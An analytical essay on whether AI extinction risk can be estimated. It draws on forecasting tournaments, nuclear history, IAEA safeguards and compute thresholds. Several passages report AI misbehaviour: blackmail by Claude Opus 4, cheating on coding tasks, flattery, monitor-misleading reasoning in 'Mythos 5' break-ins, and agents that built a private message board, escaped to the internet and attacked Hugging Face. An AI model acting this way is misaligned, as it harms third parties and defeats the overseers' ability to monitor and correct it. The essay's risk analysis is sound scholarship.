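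Their point about selection is harder to answer. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and in parts of the AI safety community, giving a high probability of doom has become a sign of commitment. That is a good reason to distrust the average of such estimates, but it doesn't establish what the right estimate is.

### The tournament

The most thorough attempt to get better numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them.

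The organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded participants for guessing what the others would forecast and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Scott Alexander's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

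The following median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 come from Narayanan and Kapoor for AI, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it for the rest.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

In the first two rows, the experts are specialists in the threat that row covers. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, even though nuclear weapons have the better theory behind them.

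Experts and superforecasters disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as they did about AI extinction, which we wouldn't expect if the lack of a theory explained their disagreement about AI. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. They were closer on nuclear catastrophe, which experts put at 8% and superforecasters at 4%. This fits the state of nuclear science, since scientists can predict how a war would kill hundreds of millions of people much better than whether anyone would survive it.

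Superforecasters also thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI more likely to cause extinction. They apparently believed that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Alexander suggests this is because an AI could hunt down the survivors.

Estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Only a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more.

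The experts may also not have been typical. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that puts unusual effort into reducing existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the small fraction of participants he met.

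The institute's separate survey of the public is another reason for caution. When the institute asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million. One of its staff thought the tournament's participants would be less suggestible, but nobody had measured how much less.

### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, in which participants could earn money for good arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much. The institute called a few participants back in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their earlier estimates.

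*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants mainly looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not be tested soon. As evidence, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that a general outlook on the world influenced all three.

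*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to identify the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom disagreed about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate, agree about what AI can do today and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

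A tested causal theory could settle such disagreements. Without one, each side can hear all of the other's arguments and still find no compelling reason to change its view.

### The first results

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had advanced faster than either the experts or the superforecasters expected. For instance, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

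The test results don't show that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction. Most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100, and when the organizers told the superforecasters to assume that it would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI rose only to 1%. Most of their optimism must therefore have come from what they thought would happen after human-level AI arrived, and the test results aren't evidence about that.

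Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate participants were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others. Two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. As Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, track records have not yet shown whose long-range estimates deserve more trust. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

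Defenders of forecasting have a good reply, which is that people who refuse to give numbers make estimates anyway. A politician who calls a risk "negligible" has estimated it, only less clearly. Numbers also commit people to something. Suppose a skeptic puts AI extinction at one in a million, and puts the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If that attack happened, the laws of probability would let the skeptic raise the first estimate to one in 10,000 at most, because

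P(extinction, given the attack) ≤ P(extinction) ÷ P(attack) = 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴.

A skeptic who would raise their estimate to one in 1,000 after such an attack should already have an estimate above one in a million. This check exposes inconsistent beliefs, but it can't show that consistent ones are true.

Forecasts can also track a changing situation. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomacy, and they knew what an invasion looks like. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts. They also welcome forecasts of AI milestones, provided the milestones matter beyond exam performance.

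### "What would falsify the hypothesis?"

Some skeptics go further and say the claims of catastrophe aren't scientific. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued this in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, asking what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complained that the usual answer was that nobody could prove a catastrophe wouldn't happen.

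Andreessen had a financial stake in the matter, since his firm had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 alone, according to TIME. GZERO Media, by contrast, accuses AI companies of trying to attract investors by exaggerating their models' power. Andreessen's questions are good ones regardless of either motive.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the same criticism in more detail. It replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose, and that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, ask for a theory that also predicts something about the models people use now. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

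Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from current models, including the blackmail by Claude Opus 4, programs that cheat at coding tasks, and chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they are poor evidence of alien preferences. That is a fair objection to the theory but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, because a very powerful AI with ordinary human vices could also do enormous harm.

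Optimists should also have to make testable claims. Suppose one person says that AI will always stay under control, and another says that it will escape once it is strong enough. Both expect chatbots to behave well until then, so years of good behavior by weak models can't show who is right.

Barnett and colleagues make the more testable claim that companies can make AI safe by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong, as engineers did with cars and planes. They think this will work because there is a long middle range between a powerless AI and one that could defeat humanity. They compare an AI in that range to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world.

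Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can test their methods only on an AI too weak to win, and that the methods must then work the first time on one strong enough to win. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mythos 5.1 took harmful action much less often than Mythos 5 in the recreated break-ins, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But developers have to notice a problem before they can fix it, and Anthropic took seven months to notice one of the original break-ins.

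### Uncertainty is not evidence of safety

The second conclusion, that a catastrophe is unlikely because nobody can explain how it would happen, is weak because it goes from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", which Scott Alexander calls a fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He was replying to Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should take the plunge. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, nobody would call it safe just because they didn't know what to expect.

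Alexander looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and rejects three. The first is that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should start with a low estimate. He replies that the estimate depends on what we count. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced a less intelligent one, which suggests a risk near 100%. (The second set is a poor match for AI, since the earlier species did not design the later ones.)

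Another version of the argument is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1%. Alexander points out that anyone can lower that figure by thinking of more outcomes. The last version is that a scenario has no probability until someone proves it. He compares this to early 2020, when officials said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although no one had done the research yet.

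These replies rebut the idea that ignorance is reassuring, but they don't support Alexander's own estimate of 33%. He says someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This has the same fault as the argument from a hundred outcomes, because it splits the possibilities into two groups and assumes they are equally likely. His 33% comes from thinking about the question for a long time, so it is the kind of judgment Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. After the tournament he lowered it to 20–25%.

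### How much does a missing theory count?

Uncertainty alone doesn't make an AI catastrophe less likely, but the lack of a theory of how one would happen can be evidence against it. If the danger were real, people who looked for such a theory might have found one by now. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much their failure should lower the probability of a catastrophe.

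Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that we live in a dangerous world, one in which advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Suppose also that in 95% of safe worlds nobody would have a tested theory of AI catastrophe at this stage. (In the other 5%, people would have one that had passed its tests so far but was wrong.) If q is the share of dangerous worlds in which nobody would have a theory yet, then

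P(dangerous, given no theory) = (0.1 × q) ÷ (0.1 × q + 0.9 × 0.95).

If q is 80%, the answer is 0.08 ÷ 0.935, or about 8.6%, so the missing theory hardly matters. If q is 10%, the answer is 0.01 ÷ 0.865, or about 1.2%. All these inputs are invented, but the same calculation with other starting points shows which of them matter:

| Starting probability | If q = 80% | If q = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
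| 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 46% | 9.5% |

Two people who both start with an estimate of 10% can therefore end up with estimates that differ by a factor of about seven, only because they disagree about q, the chance that a real danger would still lack a theory.

The history of nuclear physics has examples of both low and high q. In 1933 nobody had a theory of how to build an atomic bomb, but this was almost no evidence that a bomb was impossible, because physicists had not yet discovered fission and would have lacked a theory either way. By 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which reactions to check in the air and how to calculate the heat gained and lost. If a bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, their calculation would probably have shown it, so their failure to find a danger was strong evidence of safety.

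A skeptic can argue that a real AI danger would probably have a theory by now, because worried people have been looking for one for about 20 years, with growing resources, and a real danger should become easier to explain as AI gets closer to it. On the other side, the AI that would pose the danger doesn't exist yet, and researchers can't predict in detail how even today's models will behave in unfamiliar situations. Since they have no theory for calculating whether a model will be polite, it isn't surprising that they can't calculate whether a future one will seize power.

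For loss of control, the second argument is stronger, so q is closer to 80% than to 10%. That could change if researchers learned to predict the behavior of trained models well and still found no route to catastrophe, which would be much better evidence of safety.

People can also misuse the calculation. Someone who already considered the missing theory in arriving at 10% would count it twice by lowering the estimate again. And the missing theory is only part of the evidence, which also includes the break-ins of 2026 and the estimates of how fast AI could improve itself.

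### Fermi knew where to stop

Even if q were 100%, the estimate in the example would rise only from 10% to about 10.5%. So the lack of a theory can't be strong evidence of danger either. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that people who build something dangerous are more likely to cause a disaster if they don't understand it.

On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Chicago Pile-1, which had hardly any visible safety measures by modern standards. High school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked the bricks, and the pile stood in the middle of a city without a containment building. James Conant is said to have turned white when he found out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the pile was safe anyway because Fermi understood it. He knew about prompt and delayed neutrons, so he could work out how far the neutron multiplication factor, k, could safely rise above 1, and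 he stopped well short of that limit. Someone who knew only that bigger piles of these bricks got warmer might have kept pulling out the control rod.

The lack of a theory can make catastrophe much more likely without being evidence that a hidden danger exists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that AI has some threshold beyond which nobody can stop it. If builders with a good theory crossed such a threshold one time in a hundred, the risk would be 0.1%. If builders without one crossed it half the time, the risk would be 5%, or fifty times as high.

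Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a conversation between two people who have the bricks but no Fermi to supply a theory. One says there is no reason to worry, because scientists can't agree on where the dangerous threshold is. The other replies that this disagreement shows nobody understands the bricks yet, which is a reason to stop stacking them. The reply is persuasive because the bricks' power has already jumped when people brought them together, which suggests a process that feeds on itself. The closest equivalent for AI is the returns parameter r, and estimates of r lie on both sides of the threshold.

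The argument has a limit, because people have often built things safely enough before they understood them. Steam engines ran for more than a century before thermodynamics existed. Their boilers sometimes burst and killed people, and engineers learned from the accidents. Barnett and colleagues expect the same process to work for AI. It worked for steam because each accident was small enough that other people survived to learn from it.

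Yudkowsky and Soares accept much the same point about Chicago. They say the experiment could not have wiped out humanity, and a risk to one city was arguably worth taking during a war against Nazi Germany. They also admit that Fermi could have been wrong, as the designers of Castle Bravo were. They write that Chicago would have an exclusion zone today if some unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 faster than anyone could react. So a builder needs a theory most when a single failure would be too large to learn from, and even then the theory may be incomplete.

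### Who needs to supply which theory?

A theory of danger would explain how AI leads to catastrophe and how likely that is, while a theory of safety would explain why a particular system won't cause one. Researchers have neither for AI much more capable than today's.

Homeland Security News Wire judges AI warnings by the standard of the wartime inquiry into atmospheric ignition. Amodei fears that AI agents could take over much of the internet, which the article calls an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. It praises the physicists for investigating their own fear until the evidence was good enough for the decision they had to make.

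But the physicists took the fear seriously without extraordinary evidence. In 1942 Teller proposed a specific mechanism that others could check, though he had no evidence that the air would burn. Bethe, and later Konopinski, worked out why the mechanism would fail, and both were working for the project to build the bomb. By that precedent, someone who warns about AI has to describe a danger precisely enough for others to investigate it, and the people building the AI have to show why it won't happen.

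Many warnings about AI don't meet the first requirement, which matters because anyone can invent a disaster and no company could rule out every one. The second requirement is just as demanding. A company that can't predict how its next model will behave has not done what the physicists did, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because in their view the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That principle of government can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. A reader objected that they could hardly be confident of that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. Their claim is about cause and effect, so it needs the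 same kind of support that they ask of forecasters.

METR didn't need a theory of how AI systems acquire their aims to judge that the models that existed in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause one. That reason won't apply to a model that is capable enough, so its developer will have to explain why the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

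## What did physics give nuclear regulators, and does AI have an equivalent?

Nuclear regulators require a company to explain why its reactor is safe before switching it on, and many people want a similar rule for AI developers. According to premise 3 of the objection, such strict rules need a tested causal theory. But in the nuclear case, theory came well before regulation. By 1940 physicists had a good theory of the atomic bomb, and for the next five years governments used it to build bombs and did very little to control them.

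### What people did with theory alone

Leo Szilard tried to limit the danger when he had only the outline of a theory. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later gave it to the British navy to keep it secret. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, summarizes Katja Grace's study of these efforts. The patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and Grace found it unclear which of these Szilard wanted.

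After the discovery of fission, Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. On 22 April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published a count of the neutrons that fission releases, which showed there were enough for a chain reaction. A week later the *New York Times* ran an article about fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on the subject the same day.

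Szilard had more success in the United States. He persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and Louis Turner to delay a paper on what became the plutonium bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) writes that withholding the graphite result probably kept German physicists dependent on heavy water. But Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently overlooked it, so they might have overlooked Fermi's as well.

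Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, and he set up a committee on uranium. The American program spent only about $15 million over the next three years. When the British sent their MAUD report, which explained how a bomb could work, the committee's chairman filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. From September 1942 the government took the project seriously, spending about $1.8 billion in three years.

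A few people did propose controls before Hiroshima. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate, but Churchill dismissed the idea. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, proposed international inspections that September. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years later. No government adopted these proposals during the war.

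### After Hiroshima

Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the federal government the sole owner of bomb material in the United States and put a civilian commission in charge of it. American officials were also considering a far more radical plan, which J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote for the State Department in March 1946 (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). A United Nations agency would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. Countries would keep their power plants, which the agency would supply with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. The experts were wrong about the physics, because such fuel is impossible.

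Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on nuclear matters and survey Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries destroy their bombs within three months. At the time, only the United States had any. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

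Lasting international rules took longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections. One explanation for the delay, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is that the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other.

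So the theory alone led to secrecy and a weapons program, and regulation followed the destruction of two cities. Even the weapons programs depended on more than theory. Ord points out that governments hesitated to spend heavily on a bomb that might not work, and that the Soviet Union expanded its program as soon as Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked.

This history counts against the idea that a tested theory is what persuades governments to regulate, but it is a single, unusual case. The theory was secret until August 1945, so voters and most legislators could not have responded to it, and the few officials who knew were fighting a war. Zaidi and Dafoe also attribute the plans of 1946 to the memory of that war, new international institutions and the prestige of the atomic scientists. Public warnings about AI in peacetime might work better than Szilard's secret ones, or they might fail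 because nothing like Hiroshima has happened with AI.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Theory mattered more once governments had decided to control nuclear technology, because physicists could tell them what to look for. A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass of plutonium or enriched uranium, which an inspector can weigh.

The IAEA's glossary of inspection terms defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded:

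| Material | Significant quantity |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in less enriched uranium | 75 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

These amounts include an allowance for manufacturing waste, and they are not critical masses. The 25 kg for uranium-235 is only about half the critical mass of a bare sphere, because a bomb designer can reduce the critical mass by surrounding the sphere with material that reflects neutrons back into it, or by compressing it. Doubling the metal's density cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

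The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. Inspectors have to notice missing material sooner if it can be converted faster.

They check for missing material much as an auditor checks for missing cash:

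missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The result is seldom exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and surprise visits. They have to watch for tricks such as dummy fuel rods, or material borrowed from another plant for an inspection. Accounting covers only the sites that a government declares. After inspectors found secret nuclear activities in the early 1990s, the agency began looking harder for undeclared sites.

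The significant quantities are partly a political choice. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, and the first plutonium bomb contained about 6 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that if the IAEA also adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can't easily afford.

The agency works out how a country could obtain a bomb without judging whether the country wants one. Nuclear inspectors don't need a tested theory of when governments go to war, and nobody has one. They rely only on a theory of the mechanism, so if premise 3 also requires a theory of whether harm will occur and how extensive it will be, nuclear controls don't meet that requirement either.

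### Counting operations instead of kilograms

AI regulators count operations, the individual additions and multiplications that computers carry out while training a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53, a 2025 California law, sets one of 10²⁶. Exceeding either threshold triggers extra legal duties but not a ban.

Developers can estimate the number before they start:

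operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

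A threshold like this is clear and hard to dispute, and models that use more computation do tend to be more capable. But computation is only loosely related to danger. The count is the same whether a model trains on poetry or on virus genomes, and a small specialist model in biology could be more useful to a terrorist than a large chatbot. The count also leaves out what developers do after training, such as giving a model tools or letting it reason for longer. It doesn't indicate how a model will behave either, so nobody could have used it to predict that Mythos 5.1 would behave better than Mythos 5.

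More efficient training also makes the threshold less useful. DeepSeek released its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. That put V3 well below the European threshold, while Llama was above it, yet V3 beat Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

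Published estimates of how much more efficient AI software becomes each year range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If the gain is tenfold, developers could use 10²⁵ operations next year to match a model that takes 10²⁶ to train today. The same reduction would take about two years at threefold and nearly six at 1.5-fold. Lawmakers can lower the compute threshold to keep up, but the law would then cover many more models, most of them harmless.

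Skilled bomb designers also need less material, which is one reason the Department of Energy's figure is lower than the IAEA's. But the two figures differ only by a factor of two, some eighty years after the first bomb. Physics stops designers from using much less, and nobody knows of a similar limit for AI.

The best defense of compute thresholds is that they only select models for closer examination. Significant quantities serve a similar purpose, since 8 kg of plutonium in a guarded vault harms nobody. But regulators can't assume that a model below the compute threshold is safe, whereas they know that a country can't build a nuclear bomb with a few grams of plutonium, whatever its intentions.

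### Chips and uranium

The chips that perform computing operations are physical objects, although the operations themselves leave no trace that an inspector could weigh later. Hatz's review covers a 2024 study in which Girish Sastry and colleagues compare advanced chips with uranium. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because people can count them and only a few companies make them.

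One of the leading chips of 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a typical training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 29,000 of these chips to finish in 100 days, and they draw about 20 megawatts of power. A country would find it hard to hide a building that holds that many chips, although newer chips can do the same work in a smaller building.

Sastry and colleagues also set out where the comparison fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. And once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them. A country that has made one uranium bomb needs another load of enriched uranium for the next, but a model with a trillion parameters fits on an ordinary disk drive, and a second copy costs almost nothing. Controlling chips can therefore limit who trains the most powerful models, but not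 who has them afterwards. (Running many copies of a large model still takes many chips, so the controls don't become useless.)

Other researchers in Hatz's review disagree about how much inspectors could achieve. Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could bring the difficulty down to about that of checking nuclear treaties if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Many others doubt this, because AI software changes fast and the same program can have civilian and military uses.

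### Reactor safety needed more than physics

Physics did less to help the people who regulate power reactors. Physicists can calculate how neutrons multiply in a reactor core, which lets them guarantee some safety properties. In most reactors, for example, the cooling water also slows the neutrons enough to sustain the chain reaction, so the reaction stops by itself if the water boils away. But the radioactive fragments go on producing enough heat to melt the core if nothing cools it, and cooling depends on pumps, valves, power supplies and people.

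For years American regulators relied on engineering judgment to guard against reactor accidents. They imagined the worst accident they thought credible, usually the break of a large cooling pipe, and required equipment that could cope with it. They licensed dozens of reactors this way without being able to say how likely a meltdown was.

Probabilistic risk assessment was an attempt to find out, by combining the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and that the containment building fails one time in 10. The yearly chance of a large release of radioactivity is

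0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The weak point is the emergency cooling. Say it has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 10. Both then fail one time in 100, but only if the failures are independent. If one break in 20 also cuts the power to both pumps, the chance that cooling fails rises to about 6%, and the chance of a large release is six times as high.

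The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government. It put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the risk of an accident at any of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people with the risk of a meteorite killing that many.

Critics attacked both the method and the summary. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the study had underestimated failures with a common cause. One such failure had occurred in March 1975, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled much of its emergency cooling equipment. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.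 The panel still thought the method was worth using. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human error were a bigger danger than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on, so the accident made its method look better than critics had suggested.

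The study's overall number has held up less well. Reactors around the world have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, during which the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five cores. The study's rate implies about one such loss. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only two American designs and Chernobyl was a very different kind of reactor. But three of the five cores melted at Fukushima after a single tsunami, the kind of shared failure the critics had worried about.

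### Could anyone do this for AI?

Several groups want AI developers to assess risk as the nuclear industry does. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose that developers map the steps from each hazard to the harm it could cause and estimate how likely each step is. Independent experts would check the result, and regulators would compare it with a level of risk chosen in advance. They write that developers now mostly publish scores for what their models can do, which are inputs to such an assessment, not estimates of harm.

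An example shows what the method could offer and where it would go wrong. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt something harmful in one task out of 10,000, an automatic monitor misses one attempt in 100, and a human reviewer misses one in 10. A harmful action gets through once in ten million tasks, which at a million tasks a day is once every ten days on average.

But the failures may not be independent. In the Mythos 5 break-in, the model's biased reasoning would also have misled any monitor that read it. If the monitor in the example misses every attempt for a similar reason, ten harmful actions get through each day, a hundred times as many as if the failures were independent.

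Failure rates are also harder to estimate for AI. Engineers can test a thousand valves of the same type and expect the next one to behave similarly, but AI models are not that consistent. The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage because nobody could give a failure rate for a determined person, and an AI that worked against its safeguards would present the same problem.

Some developers and researchers prefer a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It divides a main claim, such as "this model can't help an amateur make a pathogen", into smaller claims that people can test and critics can challenge separately. One might be that amateurs with the model do no better at harmless laboratory tasks than amateurs without it. Another might be that the model was not hiding its abilities during the trial.

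A safety case doesn't require a complete theory, but it is much easier to write for a model too weak to cause the harm than for one that could. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case is no substitute for a full list of the ways things could go wrong. It can address only dangers that someone has thought of, and the designers of Castle Bravo did not foresee the danger from lithium-7.

According to Touzet and colleagues, the nuclear industry and four others they studied all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't offer such guarantees, because they don't design a model's inner workings piece by piece and can't fully explain them. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that people could prove safe.

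Some critics fear that regulators will accept weaker evidence instead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analyzing risk, and warns of a race to the bottom in how governments judge AI for military use. On this view, if AI can't meet the existing standards for safety-critical systems, governments should keep it out of those systems rather than change the standards.

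### Objections that don't depend on theory

Even a perfect theory of AI catastrophe would not settle whether nuclear institutions suit AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue against the nuclear model mainly on practical grounds in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House. Bomb materials are scarce and leave traces that inspectors can detect, while AI is mostly software with many uses. They would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in stages.

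They also say that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early on, whereas they saw no hard evidence of one from AI. They write that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could make the Earth uninhabitable. That claim goes far beyond what research on nuclear famine supports, but their practical argument doesn't depend on it.

Klyman and Piliero explain why general-purpose technology is hard to control. A country can generate nuclear power without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States therefore has agreements with nearly 50 countries that receive nuclear fuel and promise to do neither. AI has no such line between peaceful and dangerous uses, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private companies also dominate AI development, and in 2023 they built 51 notable models while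 governments built two.

AI Frontiers adds that even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more valuable incrementally. A treaty can ban a country from having any bombs, but negotiators would struggle to agree on where to set a limit for AI.

Rebecca Gibbons draws a different lesson from such contrasts in War on the Rocks, arguing that AI needs stricter oversight because it is harder to keep under control than a warhead. Armies guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by spreading their products as widely as possible. She describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a closed system. The agents set up their own message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. She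 also notes that the executives who decide to release a model are unelected, unlike the president who can order a nuclear launch.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to giving governments that power. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), he argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI resembles industrialization, which changed the whole economy. Although some factories could make weapons, free societies didn't let the state take over every factory. They banned particular weapons and uses, and Patel wants the same for AI.

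He also fears that officials would abuse vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" or "autonomy risk". A government could call a model dangerous because it criticized the president's tariffs or refused to help with mass surveillance. Physics also limited nuclear regulators' discretion, because an inspector can't easily stretch "8 kg of plutonium" to punish a critic. Compute thresholds are also hard to stretch, which is a reason to keep them even though they measure danger poorly. The closer regulators get to judging what a model might do, the more they have to rely on the terms Patel distrusts.

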